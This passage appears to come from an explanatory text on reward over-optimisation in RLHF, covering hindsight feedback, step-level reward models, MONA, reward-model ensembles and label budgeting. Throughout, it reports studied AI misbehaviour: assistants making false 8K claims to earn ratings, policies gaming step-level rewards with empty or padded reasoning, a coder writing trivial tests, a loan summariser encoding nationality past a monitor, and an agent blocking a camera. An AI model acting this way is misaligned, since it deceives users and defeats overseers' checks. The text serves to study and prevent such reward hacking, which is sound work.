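If the television turns out not to have 8K, a low rating a month later doesn't show whether the assistant misread the specifications, forgot the requirement or made up the resolution. Comparing many recommendations during training can reveal the cause, but this takes more ratings. A staff member who checked each step could mark the mistake directly.

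### Why a false promise earns a good rating

A customer who rates a recommendation on reading it has to predict how the purchase will turn out. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues analyse this problem in *RLHS*. In simplified notation, they compare two values for an answer $y$:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid y)}\left[U(s, a_y)\right] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}\left[U(s, a_y)\right]$$

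Here $s$ is the facts about the products, $a_y$ is what the customer does after reading the answer, and $U$ is the resulting utility. For foresight, the facts come from the customer's beliefs $b$, which the answer can change, while for hindsight they come from a separate model of the world, $w$, which the answer's claims do not affect.

In their marketplace experiments, buying nothing has a utility of 0 and buying an unsuitable product has a utility of −1. Buying a suitable product has a utility equal to the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scores 1.

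Suppose none of the televisions has 8K. If the assistant admits this, the customer buys nothing and her utility is 0. If it claims that the cheapest one has it and she is 90% sure this is right, her expected utility is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$. She therefore rates the false answer higher, buys the television and gets a utility of −1. Her reasoning is sound given what she believes, so more ratings from customers like her wouldn't help, because they would still reward the assistant for making the purchase sound good, whether or not its claim was true.

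### Training on simulated outcomes

Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B as assistants for an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and course advice. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated what happened after each choice. It also judged which of two conversations had provided better service, either before the outcome was revealed (immediate feedback) or afterwards (hindsight feedback). Each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

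When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B with reinforcement learning on immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose to 0.97 while their utility fell to −0.71, both on scales from −1 to 1. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but utility was positive, at 0.18. The same simulated customer supplied the ratings in both cases, so the improvement in utility came from what the customer knew when rating.

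Immediate feedback did less damage with DPO, where utility ended at −0.51. This fits the earlier argument that a policy training on its own new answers can find more ways to get high ratings from a mistaken judge, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, each of whom shopped in one of ten scenarios. Participants questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

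| Feedback used in training | First rating, out of 5 | Second rating, out of 5 | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the assistant that served people much better. But the participants were making hypothetical purchases and learned the outcome within minutes, so the study doesn't show how well people judge a product they have used for a month. The participants also tested only the finished models, and all the training feedback came from simulated customers. In a separate check with 30 people per scenario, the majority agreed with the simulated customer in all ten scenarios, which is encouraging, though the sample was small.

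The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, utility was still positive, at 0.12. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation give the assistant no reason to deceive, because its claims can't change the simulated facts. But training could exploit a consistent error. If a simulator overestimated how long one brand of television lasts, the assistant could earn better ratings by recommending that brand more often.

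Hindsight feedback also misses what the customer never learns. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained on hindsight feedback recommended one for $950 and didn't mention another that met the requirement for $770. The customer's utility was therefore about 0.81 instead of 1, but she couldn't have known. Liang and colleagues had usually revealed only how the chosen product turned out, so the assistant wasn't penalised for concealing a better one.

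### What waiting costs

The theory behind *RLHS* also shows how much a short wait can miss. Suppose the judge sees the first $N$ periods after the conversation. Let each period count for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and let rewards range from $r_{\min}$ to $r_{\max}$. The measured difference in utility between two policies can then differ from the true one by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma}$$

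With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards that vary by one point per period, the maximum error is about 3.1 points after ten periods and 0.05 after fifty. This maximum falls exponentially, but a judge who stops early can miss most of the harm from a product that fails late.

Waiting for real customers' ratings would also leave a developer with fewer labels. If 40% of customers buy something and 10% of those submit a rating a month later, 10,000 recommendations produce 400 ratings. People who buy nothing may never find out whether they were right not to buy.

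Ratings made in hindsight would also be noisier. Suppose two recommendations differ in quality, and people who can judge them accurately on reading choose the better one 75% of the time. Twelve labels are then enough for the expected result to be two standard errors above an even split. If delivery problems and luck reduce the figure to 60% in hindsight, reaching the same threshold takes 96 labels. The noisier labels are still more useful if they favour the better answer and the more precise ones favour an answer that makes a false promise.

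A month-old rating also applies to an older policy, about 144 versions behind if a new version is released every five hours, as at Cursor. The rating could still help train a reward model, but it wouldn't show how customers respond to the policy's newer behaviour.

### Human labels on each step

Most research on step-level feedback is about mathematics, where a person can check a line of working without knowing what comes next. An outcome-supervised reward model learns from whether final answers are correct, and a process-supervised one learns from whether each step is correct.

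*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution. Every step before it counted as correct and every step after it as incorrect, so 1,560 marked solutions produced 9,856 step labels.

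The kind of feedback made little difference to the final answers. When both models used a reward model to choose among 96 attempts, one that had learned only from final answers got 16.6% wrong, compared with 14.8% for one that had imitated human-written solutions. The difference was much larger in the reasoning behind correct answers. With reinforcement learning on final answers alone, at least 12.4% of solutions that reached the correct answer contained a wrong step. The best method using human step labels reduced this to 3.8%. These figures are imprecise because the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to find an error and 22.8% if one was enough.

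Surprisingly, reward models trained only on final answers predicted the human step labels better than they predicted the final-answer labels. Training a policy against one of these models reduced the share of flawed reasoning to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to GSM8K, where it is hard to reach the right number by bad reasoning. In preliminary tests, they found no significant benefit from retraining the reward model between rounds for policies that had first learned from human solutions, so they kept it fixed.

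In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder problems. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative subset of the MATH test set, and they released the 800,000 human step labels used to train it. They also found that choosing the most informative solutions for people to label reduced the amount of labelling needed. However, one fixed model wrote all the solutions at each scale, and the researchers did not use reinforcement learning to improve it. Their results show that step labels help a reward model choose among solutions, but they do not show that the reward model stays reliable when a policy trains against it.

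### Automatic labels on each step

Expert labels are expensive, so developers have looked for ways to label steps automatically. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) cites the difficulty of scaling expert annotation as its motivation. The usual method, described in *MM-PRM* (2025), is to have a model complete a partial solution several times and label the latest step with the share of completions that reach the correct final answer. If six of eight completions succeed, the step scores 0.75.

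This label applies to a single step but estimates a later outcome. A person would reject a wrong calculation, but the automatic label stays high if the model usually corrects the mistake later. The label also depends on which model writes the continuations, so one from an early policy may not suit a later policy.

The distinction matters more outside mathematics. If the television shop scored each of the assistant's statements by how often the conversation ended in a high immediate rating, a false claim about 8K would score well because it leads to satisfied customers. The score would appear more precise than a rating of the whole answer but would contain the same mistake.

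When a model acts as an agent, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers have to estimate its value from eventual outcomes, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). The paper proposes checking steps with program rules where possible. *PRO-Step* (2026) adds that when a model searches for information, the judge has to check whether each step follows logically and whether the retrieved text supports it. The television assistant needs the second check most, because a claim about resolution can sound logical and still contradict the specifications.

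### How policies exploit step-level rewards

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a policy trains on step-level scores alone. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, using scores from two public reward models that they kept fixed.

With a Skywork reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4% because the policy wrote elaborate, faulty reasoning. With a Qwen reward model, the reward reached its maximum within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero because the policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That reward model checked for the first mistake, and this sentence contains no mathematics that could be wrong.

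The researchers then rephrased the Skywork policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward on new problems from 0.25 to 0.64, but rephrasing lowered it to 0.47. Style therefore accounted for 43% of the gain. Given the policy's low accuracy, much of the rest probably came from exploiting the reward too.

In an earlier test on ordinary solutions, rephrasing barely changed the scores of a larger Skywork model. The two models may differ, or training may have exposed a weakness that ordinary solutions didn't. The problems were also too hard for such a small policy to improve much by actually solving them, so the experiment shows that these reward models can fail badly but not how often they would fail on suitable problems.

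Policies can also exploit the way a developer combines step scores. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes policies that split simple operations into many small steps when part of the reward was the average step score. For example, a solution with two correct steps and one wrong one averages 67%, but splitting the correct work into 18 steps raises the average to 95%. When the developers instead divided each step's reward by the number of steps, policies put the whole solution into a single step. Some policies also appended a different problem, which the reward model judged instead of the real one.

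Adding up the step scores discourages padding but may also discourage a policy from showing its work. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the reward for a step as $\log q$, where $q$ is the estimated probability that the step is correct. Ten steps at 95% each add up to −0.51, compared with −0.05 for one step.

Frequent updates to a reward model can't fix a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues trained a judge model that earned a bonus for making the same points as human critics. They first measured the share of human points it covered, and the judge learned to write far too many critiques. They then switched to a measure that also penalised extra points, and used a reward model that they updated throughout training. In long runs, the judge began repeating identical critiques, and its bonus rose while its choices between answers got worse. The reward model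 was learning to predict a similarity score that was already too high for repeated critiques. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the score's calculation to check for repeated arguments first.

For these reasons, *VeriGate* (2026) warns against relying on learned step-level models as the main reward. A common remedy is to combine them with a check of the final result. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes Posterior-GRPO, which makes the reward for a programming model's reasoning depend on what happens when its program runs. It also describes ARCO, which revises its criteria for judging an agent's steps as the policy changes.

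A final check would have given no reward to the empty solutions that Tiwari and colleagues describe. But it also gives the policy an incentive to choose early steps for their effect on the final result, which causes a different problem if the policy can influence the check.

### Approving steps without rewarding their outcomes

In the television shop example, the assistant might first write a checklist of the customer's requirements, which she uses a month later to rate her purchase. No television in her price range has 8K, so the assistant could earn a better rating by leaving 8K off the list. This strategy needs both the omission and the customer's later use of the list to rate her purchase.

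Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, removes the incentive by changing which rewards count towards a step. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step $i$ to maximise

$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j > i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\right]$$

which includes every later reward. MONA maximises only

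$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

where $r_i^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^{A}$ is the judge's approval, based on how useful she expects the step to be. The judge looks ahead, but training does not. In practice, the researchers split each run into separate one-step episodes before updating the policy.

Suppose a member of staff gives a checklist an approval score of 0.5 whether or not it includes 8K, because she doesn't notice the omission. The later rating is 0.2 if the list includes 8K and 0.9 if it doesn't. With no discounting, ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two scores, so it favours the omission by 1.4 to 0.7. MONA uses only the approval score, which is 0.5 for both lists, so it favours neither. If she notices the omission and lowers her approval of the incomplete list to 0.3, MONA favours the complete list, while ordinary reinforcement learning still favours the incomplete one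 by 1.2 to 0.7.

Uesato and colleagues had trained one of their policies in a similar way, choosing each step for its own score. Farquhar and colleagues point out that step-level feedback isn't usually enough, because if ordinary reinforcement learning also passes later rewards back to earlier steps, it favours steps that both look good and set up an exploit.

### Three tests of MONA

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model judged whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning trained the first model to write tests that were trivial to pass. For a sorting problem, it tested the same already sorted list ten times, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. MONA used the same rewards but didn't pass them back to earlier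 steps. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

In the second test, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Correct decisions scored 1 and incorrect ones −1, so a policy that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

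MONA reached roughly that score. The policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher by describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, and the monitor did not flag it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary policy's performance dropped sharply, but MONA's did not.

The third test was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then collect the reward for both boxes. MONA agents pushed in a single box, as intended. In a further experiment, MONA corrected a policy that initially blocked the camera.

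These are small, artificial tasks, and the researchers built each one to contain a multi-step exploit. For the programming test, they told the model to write bad programs at first, so that training had something to improve. The tests are good evidence that the mechanism works, but they don't show how often ordinary training produces such exploits.

### What MONA gives up

Suppose the television assistant asks how far the sofa is from the screen. The answer might reveal that the customer wouldn't notice the difference between 8K and a cheaper 4K television. A judge who doesn't know this may see the question as a distraction and withhold approval. MONA would then not teach the assistant to ask it, but feedback on outcomes could.

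Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback. They doubt that MONA could have produced move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which expert players at first took for a mistake. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a plan that wins is good even if nobody understands it. But when the reward may be wrong, a judge can't tell whether a strange plan is brilliant or exploits the reward.

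How much performance MONA loses depends on the judge's foresight. In theory, MONA finds the best policy if approval of each step matches the value of acting perfectly afterwards. If approval matches how well an expert would finish the task, MONA does at least as well as the expert. In the grid test, when noise was added to the approval, agents had to plan further ahead to complete the task reliably, which brought them closer to finding the exploit. In January 2025, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose exploits people could usually detect and fix.

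MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. An assistant that falsely claims a television has 8K can win immediate approval if the judge doesn't check the claim.

### When the two positions conflict

Liang and colleagues want judges to see outcomes because forecasts can be wrong, but Farquhar and colleagues want to keep outcomes out of the reward because a policy can learn to manipulate them. In their reply to *RLHS*, Farquhar and colleagues describe the sycophancy it addresses as a single-step problem. They argue that, for future superhuman systems, it would be safer to keep judging by foresight and tackle such problems in other ways.

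Their loan experiment shows how training on simulated outcomes can fail. The researchers gave each summary to a frozen model, which decided on the loan, and used the result as the approval score instead of a judge's rating of the summary. The policy again learned to hint at nationality through its tone, and the frozen model's decisions followed the hints. Training one step at a time didn't help, because the approval score already contained the outcome.

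The positions therefore conflict when a policy acts over several steps and can influence either the outcome or how people measure it, as with the checklist. Judging in hindsight rewards successful manipulation, but judging only by foresight may miss a harmful plan if every step sounds reasonable.

MONA and hindsight feedback don't conflict when an assistant makes a single recommendation and can't affect how the customer later judges it. In that case there are no later steps for MONA to ignore, and hindsight gives the judge better information. They also don't conflict when someone can check the relevant fact before approving a step. In the marketplace experiments, the important fact revealed by hindsight was whether a product had a certain feature, and this was already in the assistant's specifications. A judge with access to them could have rejected the false claim at once. Waiting is necessary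 only for facts that nobody could have checked in advance, such as whether a television breaks after six months.

For those facts, a developer could use outcomes to improve the judges' forecasts instead of rewarding particular answers. If customers return one brand unusually often, staff can stop approving recommendations for it. This weakens the incentive to manipulate outcomes but doesn't remove it, because judges would gradually learn to approve an exploit whose recorded results look good.

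## What can make up for infrequent labels?

Better-informed judgements still take people's time, so a developer may be able to collect only one or a few rounds of labels. She can reduce over-optimisation with early stopping or a stronger KL penalty, but this also limits how much the policy can improve. Otherwise, she has to get more out of the labels she has or use a cheaper judge between rounds.

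### Several reward models instead of one

Reward models trained on the same labels tend to give similar scores to familiar answers, but their scores vary more on unfamiliar ones. A wide spread therefore signals that a high score may be a mistake, and measuring it requires no further human labels.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ that $k$ reward models give an answer:

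$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \min_i r_i, \qquad \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

The average reduces the effect of one model's mistake but doesn't remove it. The minimum is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer. The last score subtracts a penalty for disagreement between the models, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

The researchers repeated the gold-reward simulation with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and five proxies, mostly of 44 million parameters each. The proxies differed only in their random seeds, which changed the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

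In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers, neither the minimum nor the penalised score led to over-optimisation, but the average still led to some when the labels were noisy. Combining models raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with a single model. The larger gain with noisy labels suggests that part of the benefit comes from cancelling random errors, which extra labels would also reduce, whether old or new.

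Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Using the minimum or the penalised score reduced it, but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, and a penalty that large clearly lowered the gold reward. Using several reward models can therefore let a policy improve further on one round of labels.

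Labels only determine the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so one reward model might score every answer to a prompt five points lower than the others. Combining the models' scores by taking the minimum would then always give that model's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty during reward model training that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero.

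### Errors that every model shares

Suppose three reward models score three answers to the same question. The numbers are an illustration, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Answer | The three scores | Average | Minimum | Penalised score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Off-topic | 4.0, −0.4, −0.3 | 1.1 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Padded list | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0 |

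One model scores the off-topic answer far too highly. The average therefore ranks it above the plain answer, but the minimum and the penalised score do not. All three models score the padded list about two points too high, so every method ranks it first. Judges comparing the padded list with the plain answer would choose the plain answer about 73% of the time, so a few fresh labels could reveal this mistake even though the reward models agree.

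Eisenstein and colleagues found errors like this with reward models trained on human labels. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out labels. But two models with different pretraining picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time, for both Reddit summaries and an assistant's replies.

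This variety made them more useful in combination. When reward models chose among sampled summaries, an average over five with different pretraining beat the starting policy 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for five that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. Reinforcement learning still exploited the combined scores:

- The share of an assistant's answers that contained lists rose to about 50%, compared with roughly 8% of the labelled answers.
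- Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source.
- When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

In the labelled data, lists were about as common among the rejected answers as among the preferred ones, so labellers don't seem to have favoured them. This suggests a gap between the reward model's predictions and labellers' preferences, which labels on the new policy's answers could narrow. The cause is less clear for length and copying, because labellers slightly preferred both. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the labelled examples.

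The same problem affects evaluation. Evaluation with a larger reward model trained on the same labels revealed less over-optimisation than evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on them. A developer who checks a policy with another reward model trained on the old labels may therefore underestimate over-optimisation.

Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses less by attaching three scoring layers to one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model. This design reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate models, with one pass over the data instead of three. But, like the 100 small networks that Asghari and colleagues used, the three layers probably make many of the same mistakes.

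### Pessimism about unfamiliar answers

The minimum and the variance penalty are both forms of pessimism, which means lowering an answer's score when that score is uncertain. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) illustrates this with two answers that have almost equal estimated rewards, one much less certain than the other. Suppose the estimates are 1.05 and 1.00, with standard errors of 0.8 and 0.1. Ordinary training favours the first answer. If the developer subtracts one standard error from each estimate, the scores become 0.25 and 0.90, and training favours the second.

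Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO assumed that the labelled answers came from the starting policy, or that the developer had a policy close to the one that wrote them. The 2026 method needs neither assumption. It could help a developer who pools labels from several rounds, or who inherits a dataset without knowing which models wrote the answers.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that predicts a distribution of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single score. One way to derive a cautious score from it is distributionally robust optimisation, which plans for an unfavourable distribution close to the predicted one. In the standard calculation, if the predicted rewards follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the cautious score is

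$$\mu - \frac{s^2}{2\tau}$$

where a smaller $\tau$ means more caution. This has the same form as the variance penalty that Coste and colleagues used, with $\lambda = 1/(2\tau)$. It therefore has the same weakness, because a distribution that is confidently wrong produces almost no penalty.

Another approach measures how unusual an answer is, even if every reward model agrees on its score. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the reward model's internal features, a list of numbers $h$ that describes each answer. The penalty is based on the distance

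$$\sqrt{(h - v)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - v)}$$

where $v$ is a reference point and $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary across the starting policy's answers. If length were the only feature, and the starting policy's answers averaged 100 words with a standard deviation of 20, a 200-word answer would be five standard deviations from the average.

A distance penalty could catch the padded list in the example if the list were unusually long. It might not stop the overuse of lists that Eisenstein and colleagues observed, because 8% of the labelled answers already contained lists. A single list is therefore not an unusual answer, even from a policy that writes lists unusually often, such as half the time. The penalty also discourages good answers that are unfamiliar.

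### Reweighting old labels

A reward model has a limited capacity, so it may fit the starting policy's typical answers well at the expense of rarer ones that the policy will favour later. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that even unlimited labels on the starting policy's answers would not remove this problem. They retrain the reward model on the old labels, giving more influence to pairs that the current policy $\pi$ is more likely to produce. Each label's weight is

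$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The probability of the human choice cancels out of the label's weight, because people's preferences between two given answers don't depend on which policy wrote them. If the chosen answer is now ten times as likely as it was at the start and the rejected one five times as likely, the label gets a weight of 10 × 5 = 50.

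On average, these weights give the same loss as new labels on the current policy's answers would. But the weights can vary so much that a few labels receive nearly all the weight. If the logarithm of each answer's probability ratio is normally distributed and the policy has moved $K$ nats, $N$ weighted labels are equivalent to only about $N e^{-4K}$ equally weighted ones. After one nat, 20,000 labels are equivalent to about 370, and after two nats, to about seven. OpenAI's final summarisation policies moved much further than two nats.

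Ackermann and colleagues first tested full weights on a toy problem in which the policy chose points on a plane. The reward model was too small to fit the whole reward surface, so reweighting could shift its accuracy to the region the policy had reached. With reweighting, the policy came close to the best possible reward in three stages, while ordinary training stalled.

For language models, raising the weights to the power of 0.001 reduced the variance but also removed nearly all of the correction, since a weight of one million becomes about 1.014. Dividing by a mixture of the old and new policies' probabilities also limited extreme weights.

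The method still produced better policies. Averaged over three seeds, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with it beat the reference summaries of Reddit posts 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels and judged the results.

However, the method also moves the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy at each stage. In a separate single-seed test, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Because the weights were so close to one, much of the remaining gain may have come from something other than reweighting, such as retraining the reward model, which changes its random errors. The toy problem is better evidence for reweighting than the language-model results are.

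Retraining the reward model every 100,000 answers worked better than retraining it every 50,000 or 25,000. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this was because they also reset the value function, a network that estimates the policy's expected reward and takes time to become accurate again.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) uses old labels differently, gradually replacing them with the reward model's own predicted probabilities. The original labels are hard, meaning that each records only which answer won, so a model that trains on them many times can become overconfident. If a label becomes an 80% preference, for example, a score gap of 1.4 points fits it best, whereas with a hard label a larger gap always fits better. The paper reports better results than with conventional training.

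Neither method adds information about kinds of answers that nobody has labelled. If none of the 20,000 labels concerns invented statistics, no set of weights can show what people think of them.

### When to spend a fixed budget

A developer who can collect labels in only a few rounds must decide how many to save for later rounds. Saved labels can cover the behaviour that training has produced, but they influence less of the training.

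Most of the direct evidence comes from simulated robots. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) got more from a small number of labels in two ways. The agent first explored without any reward, so that the first labels would cover varied behaviour. Whenever new labels changed the reward model, the researchers used the updated model to rescore all of the agent's past experience. In three movement tasks, agents trained with 1,400 simulated labels matched agents trained on the true reward. In another test, an agent trained on a hand-written reward earned the maximum score by walking on one leg, whereas 200 human choices were enough to train an agent that walked on both.

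*PEBBLE* used a uniform schedule, with the same number of labels in every session. In Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, the researchers kept the total fixed and compared this with two alternatives. At time $t$, with episodes of length $T$, the number of labels per session was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{T}{t+T} \quad \text{(early-heavy)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{T+t}{T} \quad \text{(late-heavy)}$$

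The early-heavy schedule had twice as many labels in the first session as the uniform schedule, and the late-heavy schedule had half as many. Over ten runs per task, neither gave a large improvement in most tasks. The simulated teacher never made mistakes, and the comparison measured the agents' true reward rather than how it changed with further optimisation.

A uniform schedule can also favour early behaviour more than it appears to. If a developer draws pairs at random from everything recorded so far, early recordings are available for longer. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) shows that the expected number of labels for recordings $i$ and $j$ is proportional to

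$$\frac{n_{\max}}{\max(i,j) - 1} - 1$$

where $n_{\max}$ is the final number of recordings. Out of 100 recordings, a pair whose later member is the 11th gets nine times as many labels as a pair whose later member is the 51st. To label late behaviour as thoroughly as early behaviour, a developer has to speed up labelling or deliberately sample newer recordings.

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) compared increasing, constant and decreasing numbers of labels over several rounds of DPO on a language model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It recommends the decreasing schedule and advises against the increasing one. Each round continued from the previous round's policy, so labels from earlier rounds affected more of the policies.

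The policy had already trained on 10,000 examples before the first round, and a reward model supplied the new labels. The result therefore supports collecting more labels in earlier rounds than in later ones after substantial initial training, but not collecting them all at the beginning. In the early Atari experiments, collecting all the labels on an untrained agent's play worked badly. For a developer with a few rounds, keeping some labels for later probably matters more than the exact split.

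A budget for human data also doesn't seem to need an exact split between example answers and labels for reinforcement learning. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) found that a wide range of splits came within 2–10% of the best result, and that the range widened for larger models. The experiments used one stage of training on each kind of data, so they don't show how to space labels over several rounds.

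### AI judges between human checks

A developer can also have an AI model judge answers throughout training and ask people only occasionally. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model of a rater who can choose inconsistently or have a mistaken idea of what is good. More labels average out only the inconsistency, whether the judge is a person or an AI model.

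If an AI judge overstates by five percentage points how often people prefer one kind of answer, even a million of its labels would give an estimate five points too high. An estimate from a hundred human labels would be about as accurate, because its standard error would be about five points.

AI labels are more useful when people check some of them. A developer can ask people to judge a random sample of the pairs the AI judged, then correct the AI judge's overall result by the average difference between the human and AI labels on that sample. If people and the judge disagree on 10% of pairs, about 40 checked pairs give the same precision as 100 human labels alone, provided AI labels are plentiful. But the correction applies only to the policy whose answers people checked, because the judge may be less accurate on a later policy's answers.

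Dandapanthula and colleagues found in an experiment with clinical notes that policies can exploit an AI judge. Their experiment suggests that a few checks can be enough if they cover likely exploits, although a language model made those checks instead of people.

Other experiments can't detect this kind of exploitation. Ackermann and colleagues' method raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%, but they used GPT-4.1 nano for both labelling and evaluation, so any successful exploit would also have counted as an improvement.

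They also tested an earlier method that retrains the reward model on synthetic labels for the latest policy's answers. It did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning in three of four comparisons. On Reddit summaries with the smallest policy, for example, it scored 57.1% against 62.9%. This is only moderate evidence against the method, because they had to write their own version of it. Still, the result suggests that labelling fresh answers isn't enough if the labels are unreliable.

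None of these experiments varied how often people checked the AI judge, so they don't provide a recommended interval. A developer could collect human labels when a policy improves according to its AI judge but gets worse according to a second one. Yang and colleagues took this pattern as a sign that a policy was exploiting its judge, using GPT-4 as the second judge. This would work only if the second judge hasn't learned from the same labels as the first, and scheduled human checks would still be needed to find any bias the two judges share.

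The table sets out what each substitute costs and which errors it leaves.

| Substitute | Main cost | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Average or minimum over several reward models | Training and running extra models | Prediction errors that the models share, and the whole judgement gap |
| Penalty for uncertain or unusual answers | Slower progress towards good but unfamiliar answers | Confident errors on ordinary-looking answers, and the whole judgement gap |
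| Reweighting old labels | Retraining, and far fewer effective labels as the policy moves | Prediction errors on answers unlike any that people labelled, and the whole judgement gap |
| More labels in early rounds | Fewer labels on later policies' answers | Prediction errors that appear late in training, and the whole judgement gap |
| AI labels with occasional human checks | Running the judge and paying for the checks | The AI judge's errors between checks, and any mistakes the human checkers make |
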